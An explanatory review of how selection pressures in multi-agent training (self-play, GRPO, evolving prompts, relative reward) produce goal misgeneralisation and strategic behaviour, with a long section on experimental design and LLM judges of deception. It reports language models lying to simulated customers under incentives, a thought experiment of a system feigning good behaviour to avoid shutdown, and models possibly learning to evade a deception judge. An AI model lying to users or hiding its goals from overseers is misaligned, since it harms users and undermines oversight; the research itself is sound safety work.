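# Which selection pressures in multi-agent training produce misgeneralised or strategic behaviour

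## Selection pressure, misgeneralisation and strategic behaviour: the basic ideas

In multi-agent training, a machine-learning system's reward or survival depends on what other agents do. The agents may be small neural networks that play video games, or large language models that negotiate, debate or divide up a task. Developers use such training partly because it works. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that programs that learned Go, chess and poker by playing copies of themselves found strategies beyond human expertise. Similar training can also produce agents that deceive, retaliate, collude or pursue unintended goals.

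Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning. An agent observes a situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over an episode, which is one run of the task. A co-player is any other agent, whether partner or opponent, that the agent meets in training or testing.

### What does the selecting

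A selection pressure is whatever determines which behaviours training or deployment reinforces, copies or discards. The term comes from biology, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) applies it to AI systems in much the same sense. The term covers several quite different mechanisms.

The strongest selection pressure today is gradient descent. For every parameter in a neural network, the training algorithm calculates which small change would improve the score, then makes that change. Hammond and colleagues liken this to the development of a single organism, because one network changes gradually, without reproduction or death. Updating a pretrained language model with a reward signal is called reinforcement fine-tuning. In rejection fine-tuning, a cruder related method, the developer samples several outputs, keeps the preferred one and trains the model to imitate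 it.

Selection can also act on whole agents. In an evolving population, successful agents leave copies, often with small mutations, and unsuccessful ones drop out. Traits can also spread by luck, so a change in the population does not prove that selection caused it. Experimenters can check this with a neutral condition, a control in which agents vary and leave copies but success does not affect which ones do. Even when selection is at work, it may not have favoured the trait that spread. That trait may be a correlated trait, which changes only because it is linked to another trait under selection.

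An agent built on a language model can change its behaviour without changing its parameters, by rewriting its own instructions after seeing how well they worked. This can be much faster than retraining. Users and developers also apply selection pressure whenever they replace one model with another because of how it performed. Cancelling a subscription doesn't update the model's parameters, but it makes the behaviours that lost the customer less common.

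Hammond and colleagues distinguish selection pressure from competitive pressure, which can exist where nothing adapts. Two chess programs with frozen parameters compete in every game, but the results change neither program. If the organiser retires the loser and copies the winner, the same games create selection pressure. Selection pressure can also exist without competition, as when a network learns to solve mazes alone.

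Selection can act on a capability, which is something an agent is able to do, or a disposition, which is something it tends to do. The two interact. An agent that cannot lie convincingly gains little from trying, so a disposition to deceive may appear only after the ability does.

### Goals that fit the training and fail outside it

A policy can score highly in training and still be the wrong one. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) consider an agent trained on a reward R that then meets situations unlike those in training. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent then earns little reward under R because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward, R′. They call R the intended objective and R′ the behavioural objective.

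Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the experimenters moved it elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

The definition depends heavily on the word "capably", for which Langosco and colleagues give a formal test. They ask whether an observed trajectory is better explained by an agent pursuing one of a range of possible rewards or by a "device", a fixed policy with no aim. Misgeneralisation requires a low test reward and trajectories that are more probable under the agent explanation. In a small gridworld, the test classified policies correctly. It gave a policy that walked to the goal's old location a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, and one that got stuck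 a probability of 0.07. However, the calculation becomes intractable in large environments, and they concede that multi-agent systems do not fit the scheme naturally, so work on multi-agent training still has to rely on the informal definition.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the system must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting. If it is not, its failure does not count as goal misgeneralisation.

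Training can leave a wrong goal in place because reward does not always distinguish it from the intended one. If two policies choose the same actions in every training situation, they collect the same reward, so reward alone gives no basis for selecting one over the other. Shah and colleagues state this for learning systems in general. Training picks a function by its score on the training data, so when two functions both score well but differ on the test data, something other than the score determines which one emerges. The outcome depends partly on chance, such as the random starting values of the parameters, and partly on inductive bias, the tendency of a given architecture and algorithm to find some solutions more readily than others. Langosco and colleagues expect this bias to favour proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that yield reward more often.

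Misgeneralisation doesn't require a mistake in the reward. A misgeneralising agent scores badly on the reward it was trained with, whereas bad behaviour that results from rewarding the wrong thing scores well.

Misgeneralisation can arise even in a simple gridworld. Shah and colleagues placed an agent on a 14 × 14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. Collecting an apple gave +1, and collecting a shield gave nothing. Colliding with a monster gave −1 unless the agent carried a shield, in which case the monster and one shield disappeared. The best policy is therefore to concentrate on shields while monsters remain and on apples afterwards.

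The experimenters trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, then ran all of them for 200 steps. Monsters are almost always around in the first 25 steps. Agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and picked up fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes, taking shields only about as often as a random agent would once the monsters were dead.

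A rough calculation explains the difference. Compare a policy that always prefers shields with one that switches to apples when the monsters are gone. Their training rewards differ by about

(monster-free steps per episode) × (extra apples per monster-free step).

In a 25-step episode, the left-hand factor is close to zero, and so is the penalty for the wrong policy. The agent had some evidence against "always prefer shields", since it ate apples and never earned anything for a shield, but this evidence made almost no difference to its score. The short-episode agents ended up somewhere between the intended goal and a fixed preference for shields.

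The comparison isolates episode length fairly well. Longer episodes give agents both more time without monsters and more time in which an early shield can be useful. But the extra time to use a shield should make shields more attractive, so it can hardly explain why the short-episode agents were the ones that hoarded them.

The monsters here follow a fixed rule and don't learn, so this is not multi-agent training. But as in multi-agent training, an agent's behaviour created the unfamiliar situation, because the agent's own success left the grid free of monsters. When co-players learn, each agent keeps changing the situations the others face. An agent may also learn a goal tied to a co-player. For example, one agent that had learned to follow an expert partner kept following a partner that led it the wrong way.

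### Behaviour that works through other agents

Strategic behaviour is behaviour that works by its effect on what other agents believe or do. In poker, for example, bluffing with a large bet on a weak hand works only if the opponent believes the bluff and folds. Threats, false promises and sellers' tacit agreements to keep prices high work the same way. In a hidden-role game such as Werewolf or Avalon, some players must conceal which side they are on, so deception is part of playing well.

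Strategic behaviour may be what the reward favours. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained language models with standard reinforcement learning in social dilemmas, games in which individual incentives undermine the collective result. The models initially tended to cooperate, but became opportunistic enough to exploit even advanced models. The training rewarded opportunism, so this was not misgeneralisation.

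Strategic behaviour becomes misgeneralised when it persists where it is no longer rewarded or wanted. Suppose a model learns to overstate its side's needs in negotiations. If it later gives its own user inflated figures in a budgeting task, where exaggeration gains nothing and the user wants the truth, the behaviour has misgeneralised. If the developer never wanted exaggeration in the negotiations either, the training reward was at fault to begin with. A single lie in deployment is not enough to identify which of these happened, because that depends on what training rewarded and whether the lie would still be rewarded.

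The two phenomena can also combine. In a thought experiment, Shah and colleagues describe two very capable systems, one that does what its designers intended and another that has a different goal and behaves well in training only because it would otherwise be shut down. Both behave identically in training, so no training score can distinguish them. This possibility is why strategic behaviour worries people who would otherwise be content with test results.

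### Three kinds of game

Whether a reward favours strategic behaviour depends heavily on how much the players' interests align. Each cell in the tables below gives A's payoff, followed by B's.

In a common-interest game all players rank the outcomes identically. Two drivers who approach each other on a narrow road are close to this:

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
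| A keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A driver gains nothing by lying to the other, but the two can still fail to coordinate. Both conventions are Nash equilibria, meaning that no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and training may settle on either. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention for making way for emergency vehicles and another on the Indian one, which requires drivers to pull over to the opposite side. Together the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this fine-tuning. Developers can also create a common interest by giving every agent the same reward, as *Avalon-M1* (2026) does with a team of language models.

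In a zero-sum game the payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so whatever one player gains the other loses. Rock-paper-scissors is the usual example:

| | B: rock | B: paper | B: scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: rock | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| A: paper | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A: scissors | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

Misleading the opponent about one's next move only helps here. No single move is best against every opponent, so selection favours different moves depending on what the opponents currently play, and training can cycle through the same strategies.

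Most real dealings are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The prisoner's dilemma, with the prison terms that Zhang and colleagues use written as negative payoffs, looks like this:

| | B denies | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| A denies | −2, −2 | −8, −1 |
| A confesses | −1, −8 | −7, −7 |

A serves one year less by confessing, whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both therefore confess and serve seven years each, when they would have served two each if neither had confessed.

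These payoffs are absolute rewards because each player's score depends only on their own prison term. A relative reward pays an agent for doing better than other agents. If each player's reward becomes their own payoff minus the other's, mutual denial and mutual confession are both worth 0, while confessing when the other player denies is worth 7. The five years that each could have saved by cooperating no longer affect the reward, and the mixed-motive game becomes zero-sum.

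### Self-play and GRPO

Self-play, one of two training methods that recur throughout this literature, trains an agent against current or past copies of itself. OpenAI used it to train OpenAI Five to play the team video game Dota 2 without human gameplay data. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that the agent played 80 per cent of its games against its latest version and 20 per cent against past versions, and that a past version became less likely to be selected again after losing to the current agent.

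The opposition therefore improves along with the agent, and nobody has to design it, but every co-player comes from the same lineage. Playing against a copy of itself also does not guarantee that an agent will cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, a standard update treats the other copy's choice as a fixed part of the environment, so it pushes the agent towards confessing, even though the copies share parameters and would both do better if both denied.

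Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a method for updating language models from rewards. Proximal policy optimisation, an older algorithm, needs a separate network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a variant that uses fewer computing resources because it removes this network. The company DeepSeek later used GRPO for its reasoning model R1, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) reported that R1 was influential among AI researchers.

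GRPO does without the extra network by sampling a group of answers to the same question, 64 of them in *DeepSeekMath*. A reward model or an automatic checker scores each answer, and the algorithm converts the score rᵢ of answer i into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It limits these changes by capping the size of each update and penalising drift from a reference model.

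Suppose the rewards are 0 or 1, as in the version that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes, and one answer in four succeeds. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the successful answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If only one answer in 64 succeeds, its advantage is about 7.9. Training can therefore strongly reinforce a trick that the model rarely finds, as soon as the trick is rewarded. If all the answers get the same reward, the advantages are zero and the reward provides no training signal.

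The "relative" in GRPO's name refers to comparison among a policy's own samples, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also stresses. GRPO does not in itself reward the policy for beating other agents, and an opponent can affect that comparison only through the samples' scores. *Loyal Agents* (2026), for example, trains models to protect the interests of the person they act for. A language model that stays fixed throughout training plays the counterparty, and its inferences from a response determine part of the reward. GRPO then ranks that response against the trained model's other responses to the same prompt.

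GRPO can use a relative reward by scoring each answer as the agent's result minus the opponent's. If the opponent's result is the same whichever answer the agent gives, the subtraction lowers every score and the group mean by the same amount, so the advantages do not change. They change only when the agent's answer affects the opponent's result. The relative reward therefore adds an incentive to lower the opponent's result.

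### The questions left open

Hammond and colleagues think it plausible that evolution favoured vengefulness, aggression, dishonesty and spite towards outsiders in humans, and that competitive training could favour similar traits in machines, particularly where developers select systems by their performance relative to others. But this is an argument by analogy, and they leave open whether agents rewarded for relative performance are more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for absolute performance. Answering this requires comparing agents that differ in how they are rewarded and as little as possible in any other way.

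In 2025 Hammond and colleagues judged it largely unknown whether the effects of selection pressures in multi-agent training persist after fine-tuning, and whether they appear when agents receive tasks outside the original training distribution. A habit of bluffing that disappears with the next round of training, or appears only in card games, is a much smaller problem than one that spreads to other tasks. Such spread is at least conceivable, since language models can show emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour more broadly.

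## How experiments isolate a selection pressure

Suppose an experimenter trains a group of agents on relative reward and they become aggressive. The reward may be responsible, or the agents might have become aggressive under any reward, because the game favours aggression or because long training made them more capable. To find out, the experimenter needs a second group with the same starting parameters, game, co-players and amount of training, but a different selection rule.

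*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) illustrates how misleading a single trained group can be. The experimenters fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight language model, as a customer-service agent. Its simulated customers were entitled to something, such as a refund, that the company preferred not to give. Another language model marked which of the agent's sampled dialogues contained a lie. The experimenters then trained one version of the agent to imitate the dialogues with lies and another to imitate those without.

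The experimenters measured how often the agent's lies succeeded in dialogues that gave it no incentive to lie. The success rate was 41 per cent before training, 77 per cent after training on lies and 76 per cent after training on honest dialogues. Something common to both kinds of training, rather than the selection rule, was apparently responsible for the increase, although the test dialogues contained few lies and the estimates are imprecise.

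Opposite selection rules can also differ in how many training examples they supply. In another experiment from the same study, selection depended on how each dialogue ended. When the model was trained towards the outcome the customer was entitled to, its rate of lying under an incentive fell from 51 to 40 per cent. Training towards the company's preferred outcome left the rate almost unchanged at 52 per cent. However, only 10 per cent of the untrained model's dialogues ended as the company wanted, compared with 49 per cent that ended as the customer was entitled to expect, so the company's rule supplied far fewer examples to imitate. The rate may have barely changed because the model is hard to train to lie, or because it had less training in lying.

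Training can also change behaviour without selecting for anything. A neutral condition reveals such changes in an evolving population, and the equivalent for a fine-tuned model is further training on outputs picked at random. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) fine-tuned models on sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that a simulated audience preferred, then compared them with the same models before training. This comparison measures the effect of the whole procedure, but it cannot separate the effect of the audience's preferences from the effect of training a model further on its own writing.

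Experiments should measure behaviour separately from the reward. A higher approval rating shows that training for approval worked, but it does not show what the agent did to win that approval. El and Zou therefore used another model to check each message for problems such as misrepresentation, and did not use these checks in training.

An agent may also have learned a response to particular partners rather than a general disposition. Hammond and colleagues want evaluations to vary the co-players as well as the environment, and point out that many theoretical results assume the other agents learn in similar ways. A thorough experiment would test agents from both training conditions with their own partners, with the other group's partners and with agents new to both groups. If the two groups behave differently only with their own partners, the partners may be causing the difference.

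### What different kinds of agent can show

Small reinforcement-learning agents usually start from random parameters, so they have not learned habits from human text. Experimenters can change one feature of the training, as Shah and colleagues did with episode length in their gridworld, and each run takes little enough compute to repeat many times. But the game limits what the agents can do. An agent that can only move around a grid cannot make a false promise, and "aggression" may be the experimenter's name for a pattern of movement.

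Language models can make false promises, but they already have dispositions from pretraining and earlier fine-tuning. Training in the experiment may create a behaviour or merely bring out one that was already there, so experimenters have to measure the model's behaviour beforehand and preferably try several models. Training is also expensive, so runs tend to be short and repeated only a few times. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception*, 50 steps of GRPO changed the rate of lying by only about two percentage points in either direction. A null result from such brief training is weak evidence of what longer training would do.

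Studying evolving prompts takes less compute because experimenters don't have to retrain the model, and they can read exactly what each agent inherited. But a new prompt can only draw out abilities the underlying model already has. Who revises the prompts also matters. In the Bidding Arena, where agents compete for contracts, each agent rewrites its own instructions after reflecting on its results, so its reasoning about the competition contributes to how the instructions change.

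When experimenters prompt agents to compete, nothing reinforces, copies or discards any behaviour, so the results show how models respond to incentives, not how selection changes them. The main experiment in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception* is a careful example. It gave 18 models a customer-service role and counted only cases in which the model had first correctly answered a neutral question about the customer's entitlement. With no conflicting incentive, no model with a reported control rate made false claims in more than 2.1 per cent of cases. Under a private instruction to protect the company's money, which did not mention lying, GPT-5.5 never lied, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half the cases.

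These results are still useful for studying selection because they show the variation that selection would act on. They also help separate disposition from ability. With distrustful customers, Gemini-2.5-Flash lied in 9 per cent of cases when it had only the incentive and in 88 per cent when its instructions told it to deceive. But the 18 models differ in data, size and training method, so comparing them cannot identify which selection pressure made some of them more honest.

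### Evolution in a simulated market

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) studied selection on prompts with an explicit neutral condition. Each population contained 20 agents, all running on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent in a population worked on the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

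Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500. In the token market, errors cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every output token, a small piece of text generated by the model. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the population. To replace it, the experimenters picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the same language model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". The rewriting instruction did not mention the market.

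An agent's expected profit per round was therefore:

accuracy market: 100 − 500 × (probability of a wrong answer)

token market: 100 − (number of output tokens)

Agents in both markets began with 37 per cent accuracy and wrote about 310 tokens per problem. The average agent therefore lost about 215 units a round in the accuracy market and 209 in the token market, and would go bankrupt in about five rounds in either. To break even, it needed 80 per cent accuracy in the accuracy market, or answers of no more than 100 tokens in the token market.

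In the neutral condition there was no money. The experimenters removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. They ran each condition ten times, with these average results:

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Tokens charged | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
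| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The rise of 29 percentage points in the neutral condition was not statistically significant, but it is too large to dismiss. Pilgrim and colleagues say they cannot rule out mutation bias, a tendency of the rewriting step to push prompts in one direction whatever the selection rule. This bias may have made the prompts more elaborate, which would raise both accuracy and token use. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that their earlier study of how cooperation evolves among language-model agents could not exclude such a bias either.

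Comparison with the neutral condition changes which selection pressure appears stronger. Accuracy rose by 57 points from the first round in the accuracy market and fell by 27 in the token market, which suggests that fining errors had the larger effect. Compared with the final neutral population, however, accuracy was 27 points higher in the accuracy market and 57 points lower in the token market. Selection in the token market apparently counteracted a drift towards longer and better answers.

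This subtraction is only approximate, because mutation bias accumulates as new prompts replace old ones. The token market and the neutral condition each replaced about two agents per round, but the accuracy market replaced only 0.74. Less bias accumulated there, so the neutral comparison probably understates the effect of selection in that market. Final accuracy still differed significantly from the neutral level in both markets. Token use differed significantly only in the token market, so Pilgrim and colleagues do not attribute its rise in the accuracy market to selection.

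### The collapse in accuracy as a correlated trait

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, even though no rule penalised correct answers, because token use and accuracy are correlated traits in these agents. The experimenters had turned off the model's extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons at length before answering, so any written working had to appear in its ordinary output. Prompts that shortened the output therefore also reduced the working. Surviving prompts in the token market included "You are a silent calculator", while those in the accuracy market contained advice such as "Work through each problem step by step".

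Evolutionary biologists have a standard equation for this. For two traits, accuracy A and token use T, it gives the expected change in average accuracy per generation as:

ΔA = G_AA × β_A + G_AT × β_T

Here β_A and β_T measure how strongly selection acts directly on each trait, G_AA is the heritable variance in accuracy, and G_AT is the heritable covariance between the traits. The token market did not reward accuracy, so β_A was zero. Shorter answers were more profitable, so β_T was negative. Because G_AT was positive, accuracy had to fall.

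Across all 1,751 agents that completed at least one task, average accuracy and average token use had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was still 0.78 in the neutral condition, where selection could not have produced it, so it seems to come from the way the model does arithmetic.

The agents from the token market would badly serve a buyer who wanted correct answers, but this is not goal misgeneralisation, because the market paid for wrong answers and charged for working. The agents did better by its rules as they became less accurate. They had no memory, received no feedback and never learned what earned or cost them money, so none of them set out to exploit the payment rule.

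Because of this ignorance, no agent could have changed its behaviour by reasoning about the incentives, which makes the experiment a clean demonstration of selection. For the same reason, the study provides no evidence about strategic behaviour. Getting a multiplication wrong is not deception, and the agents could not talk, trade or respond to one another. Bankruptcy depended only on an agent's own results, and other agents' results mattered only when the experimenters ranked the survivors to choose a parent.

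The accuracy and token markets also differ in both the fine and the charge, so comparing them directly does not isolate the effect of either. Comparing each with the neutral condition is more informative, but the replacement rate still changes along with the payment rule, because it depends on bankruptcy. Pilgrim and colleagues did not try a market with both a fine and a charge, which would resemble one where buyers check the work. They used one model and one kind of task, adjusted some settings in a pilot, and did not test the evolved prompts on other tasks.

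### Why the run is the unit of analysis

Each condition ended with 200 living agents, but Pilgrim and colleagues averaged each run and treated the averages as ten observations, because agents in the same population share ancestors. In eight of the ten token-market runs, the whole final population descended from a single founding agent. When twenty related agents have the same terse prompt, counting them as twenty separate results would overstate the evidence.

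A textbook formula gives a rough idea of how much information is lost:

effective number of observations = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

N is the total number of agents, m is the number in each run, and ρ is the correlation between agents in the same run. With 200 agents in runs of 20, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the effective number of agents to about 19. If all the agents in a run behaved identically, the effective number would be 10.

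The same problem arises without evolution. A thousand games played by one trained network show a lot about that network, but little about whether a second round of training would produce a similar one. El and Zou average their harm measurements over three repetitions on the same trained models, so their small standard deviations do not cover differences between training runs. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception* trained each configuration twice, and its confidence intervals reflect variation among dialogues more than between training runs.

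The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect and on the test. Pilgrim and colleagues compared the first and last rounds using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is based on the direction and relative size of the change in each run. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme by chance. Its smallest possible two-sided value is 2/2ⁿ, which occurs when all n runs move in the same direction. With five runs, the p-value can't fall below 0.0625, so it misses the usual threshold of 0.05 however large the effect. With ten runs, it can be as low as 0.002, as it was for accuracy in the accuracy market.

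Pilgrim and colleagues corrected for having made 12 comparisons, because testing many things turns up some differences by chance. The correction raised the earlier p-value of 0.002 to 0.016. For accuracy in the neutral condition, it raised the p-value from 0.039 to 0.117, so the drift was no longer significant, though it would have been if they had tested nothing else.

### Language models as judges of deception

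Arithmetic has an answer key. Deception usually does not, and experiments produce far more dialogues than people can read, so researchers often have a language model label them. They check this judge by comparing its labels with human ones on a sample. Simple agreement can flatter a judge. If 95 per cent of messages are honest, a judge that never flags anything is right 95 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

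κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The judge that never flags anything gets a kappa of zero, and perfect agreement gives one.

In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception*, two people labelled 60 items and settled their disagreements. Only two of five candidate judges met the study's standards for kappa and false accusations on both halves of the sample. The chosen judge, GPT-5.1, reached a kappa of 0.815, and when it found a lie, the human labels disagreed about 9 per cent of the time. The judge also had to quote the false claim, and a finding counted only if the quotation matched the agent's words.

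How closely people agree with each other sets a practical limit on how well a model judge can be validated against them. *Lies We Can See* (2026), on deception in simulated social interactions, reports a kappa of 0.709 between its judge and people, and 0.792 between people. Subtle cases are harder for both people and model judges to label. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models go along with breaches of research integrity, had people audit 1,000 responses. Agreement was lowest for covert requests, both among the human annotators and between them and the model judges.

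Using several model judges doesn't solve this. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) had four models label the same 600 responses, but cautions that agreement among them doesn't show they are accurate, because there is no established right answer for which responses were deceptive. A judge's reliability also depends on the trait. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), the correlation between human and model ratings of individual responses was 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference. The correlation was substantially higher for averages over each model's responses, so a judge that is unreliable on individual responses may still be useful for comparing models.

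Rare behaviour is especially difficult to measure. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) found this in a task unrelated to deception, checking sentence pairs in a grammar test. A panel of language models flagged only 1.7 per cent of the pairs when it should have flagged 5.5 per cent, even though the models agreed with the human majority more often than a panel of five people did. False alarms can distort the results as much as misses. If one message in 100 is deceptive, and a judge catches 90 per cent of deceptive messages but wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest ones, more than two-thirds of the messages it flags will be honest.

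El and Zou's measurements are in this range. Their judge flagged misrepresentation in 0.91 per cent of one model's sales pitches before training and 1.43 per cent after rejection fine-tuning, a relative increase of 57 per cent but an absolute increase of only about half a percentage point. People had checked the judge on ten positive and ten negative examples, and it classified all the negative ones correctly. Ten examples are too few to distinguish a false-alarm rate of zero from one of half a per cent, so a slight change in how often the judge wrongly flagged honest pitches could account for the whole increase.

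Comparisons between conditions are often more reliable than the rates measured in each. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception* relabelled stored dialogues with four other judges, which changed the measured rate of lying by 3 to 7 percentage points on average and by as much as 20 in individual cases. With every judge, the rate was still higher under instructions to deceive than under an incentive alone. Labelling errors that are equally common in both conditions mostly shrink the difference between them, but errors that training makes more common in one condition can create a difference where none exists, for example if a model has adopted a salesy style that the judge mislabels as dishonesty.

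Using the same judge to select the training data makes this problem worse, because training can then favour the judge's mistakes. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception*, GPT-5.1 both graded the dialogues for one training experiment and evaluated the resulting models, which the study lists as a limitation. A model trained to avoid the judge's lie label might become more honest, or might only learn to lie in ways that GPT-5.1 misses. A different judge or human readers would have to check the dialogues to find out which happened.

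## Rewarding agents for beating other agents

An agent rewarded for how well it does relative to others can gain by doing better itself or by making the others do worse. Hammond and colleagues left open whether such rewards make agents more prone to conflict, but a short calculation shows when these rewards give an agent a reason to cause harm.

### When harming a rival pays

Suppose an act costs the agent 1 point and costs one rival 3. Under absolute reward, the agent's reward changes by −1, so training discourages the act. Now let the reward be the agent's own score minus the average score of its N − 1 rivals. The harm lowers that average by 3/(N − 1), so the reward changes by

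−1 + 3/(N − 1)

If the act lowers every rival's score by 3 points, the average also falls by 3, and the reward rises by 2 however many rivals there are.

| Number of agents (N) | Change in reward if one rival loses 3 | Change in reward if every rival loses 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +2 | +2 |
| 3 | +0.5 | +2 |
| 4 | 0 | +2 |
| 5 | −0.25 | +2 |
| 10 | −0.67 | +2 |

More generally, an act that lowers the agent's own reward by c and one rival's by h improves the agent's relative score when N is less than 1 + h/c. In larger groups, the agent takes the whole loss but shares the benefit with bystanders, whose relative scores also improve. But a larger group doesn't remove the incentive if one act can hurt every rival, for example by using up a common resource or jamming a shared communication channel.

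The protection also depends on averaging. If only the winner gets a reward, an agent can gain by sabotaging a single rival in a field of any size, provided that rival would otherwise have won. An audience that chooses between competing messages, as in El and Zou's experiments, rewards agents this way.

### Spite in finite populations

Biologists call it spite when an individual accepts a loss to inflict a larger one on another. Selection can favour spite even if nobody designs a reward for relative performance. In a population of fixed size, a strategy can spread only by displacing others, so its spread depends on how well it does compared with them.

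An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that a rare mutant cannot displace once everyone uses it. The standard definition assumes an infinite population, in which a single mutant has no noticeable effect on the average payoff of the rest. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) extended the concept to finite populations, where a mutant can gain an advantage by lowering the others' payoffs.

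Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, applied this reasoning to firms. Milton Friedman had conjectured that firms survive by maximising profit. Schaffer showed that the conjecture can fail if firms have market power, meaning their decisions affect the market price. A firm that gives up some profit reduces its chances of survival, but it may still outlast its competitors if it reduces theirs by more.

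In a small example, two firms sell the same product, and each unit earns a profit of 12 minus the total number of units the two firms make. If each makes 4 units, the profit per unit is 4 and each firm earns 16. Neither can earn more by changing its output alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

If one firm nevertheless makes 5 units, the profit per unit falls to 3. That firm then earns 15 and its rival 12, so it has given up 1 in profit to reduce its rival's by 4. If the rival copies the more successful firm, both make 5 units and earn 10 each. If one firm then increases its output to 6 units, it earns 6 and its rival 5, so the rival again has a reason to copy. Once both make 6 units, profits are zero and producing more no longer gives either firm an advantage.

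The outcome is the same with more than two firms, because extra output lowers the price for every rival. As long as each unit sells at a profit, the firm that sells the most earns the most. Spite between sellers benefits customers by lowering prices.

*Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) shows that relative reward makes every symmetric two-player game zero-sum, not only the prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example of two drivers on a narrow road, the relative payoff is zero in every outcome, so the drivers have no reason to cause a collision or to avoid one.

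Duersch and colleagues also show that a finite two-player game of this type has a stable single action unless every action loses to some other action, as in rock-paper-scissors.

In an early computational study, *An Illustration of the Essential Difference between Individual and Social Learning*, Vriend (2000) came close to isolating the effect of relative selection. He compared two versions of a genetic algorithm, a program that varies and selects rules, in a market of competing producers. Selection compared rules across firms in the social version and within each firm in the individual version. Social learning led to the competitive outcome, which corresponds to 6 units each in the example above, and individual learning led to the Nash equilibrium. However, Arifovic and Maschek (2006), in *Revisiting Individual Evolutionary Learning in the Cobweb Model*, note that an earlier model of Arifovic's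 had reached the competitive outcome under both kinds of learning, so other details of the algorithm may also matter.

Both versions have close parallels in machine learning. GRPO resembles individual learning because it compares a policy's outputs with one another. Copying the best agents in a population compares the agents with one another, so it can favour spite even when every agent's reward is absolute. It can favour spite only if agents can affect each other's scores, which they could not do in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market.

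Population size may matter less than how many agents selection compares at a time. The replicator equation, a standard model of evolution in large populations, rules out spite. *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* (Morgan and Steiglitz, 2003) proposed a modified version in which selection depends on local outcomes. If selection depends on who wins each pairing, N in the spite calculation is effectively 2, even in a population of thousands.

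### When spiteful preferences are stable

An agent can behave spitefully without valuing harm to others, for example if it overproduces from habit. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, ask when evolution favours agents that care about other agents' results. In the models they start from, each player maximises

own payoff + α × (the other player's payoff)

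A positive α represents altruism, a negative α spite, and α = 0 selfishness. With two players, α = −1 is the same as relative reward. In these models, however, selection depends only on a player's own payoff.

The example of the two firms is a special case of the game that DiGiovanni and colleagues use for illustration. If both firms have the same α and each knows the other's, each makes 12/(3 + α) units:

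| α of both firms | Units made by each | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (each values the other's profit as its own) | 3 | 18 |
| 0 (selfish) | 4 | 16 |
| −1/3 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| −1 (relative reward) | 6 | 0 |

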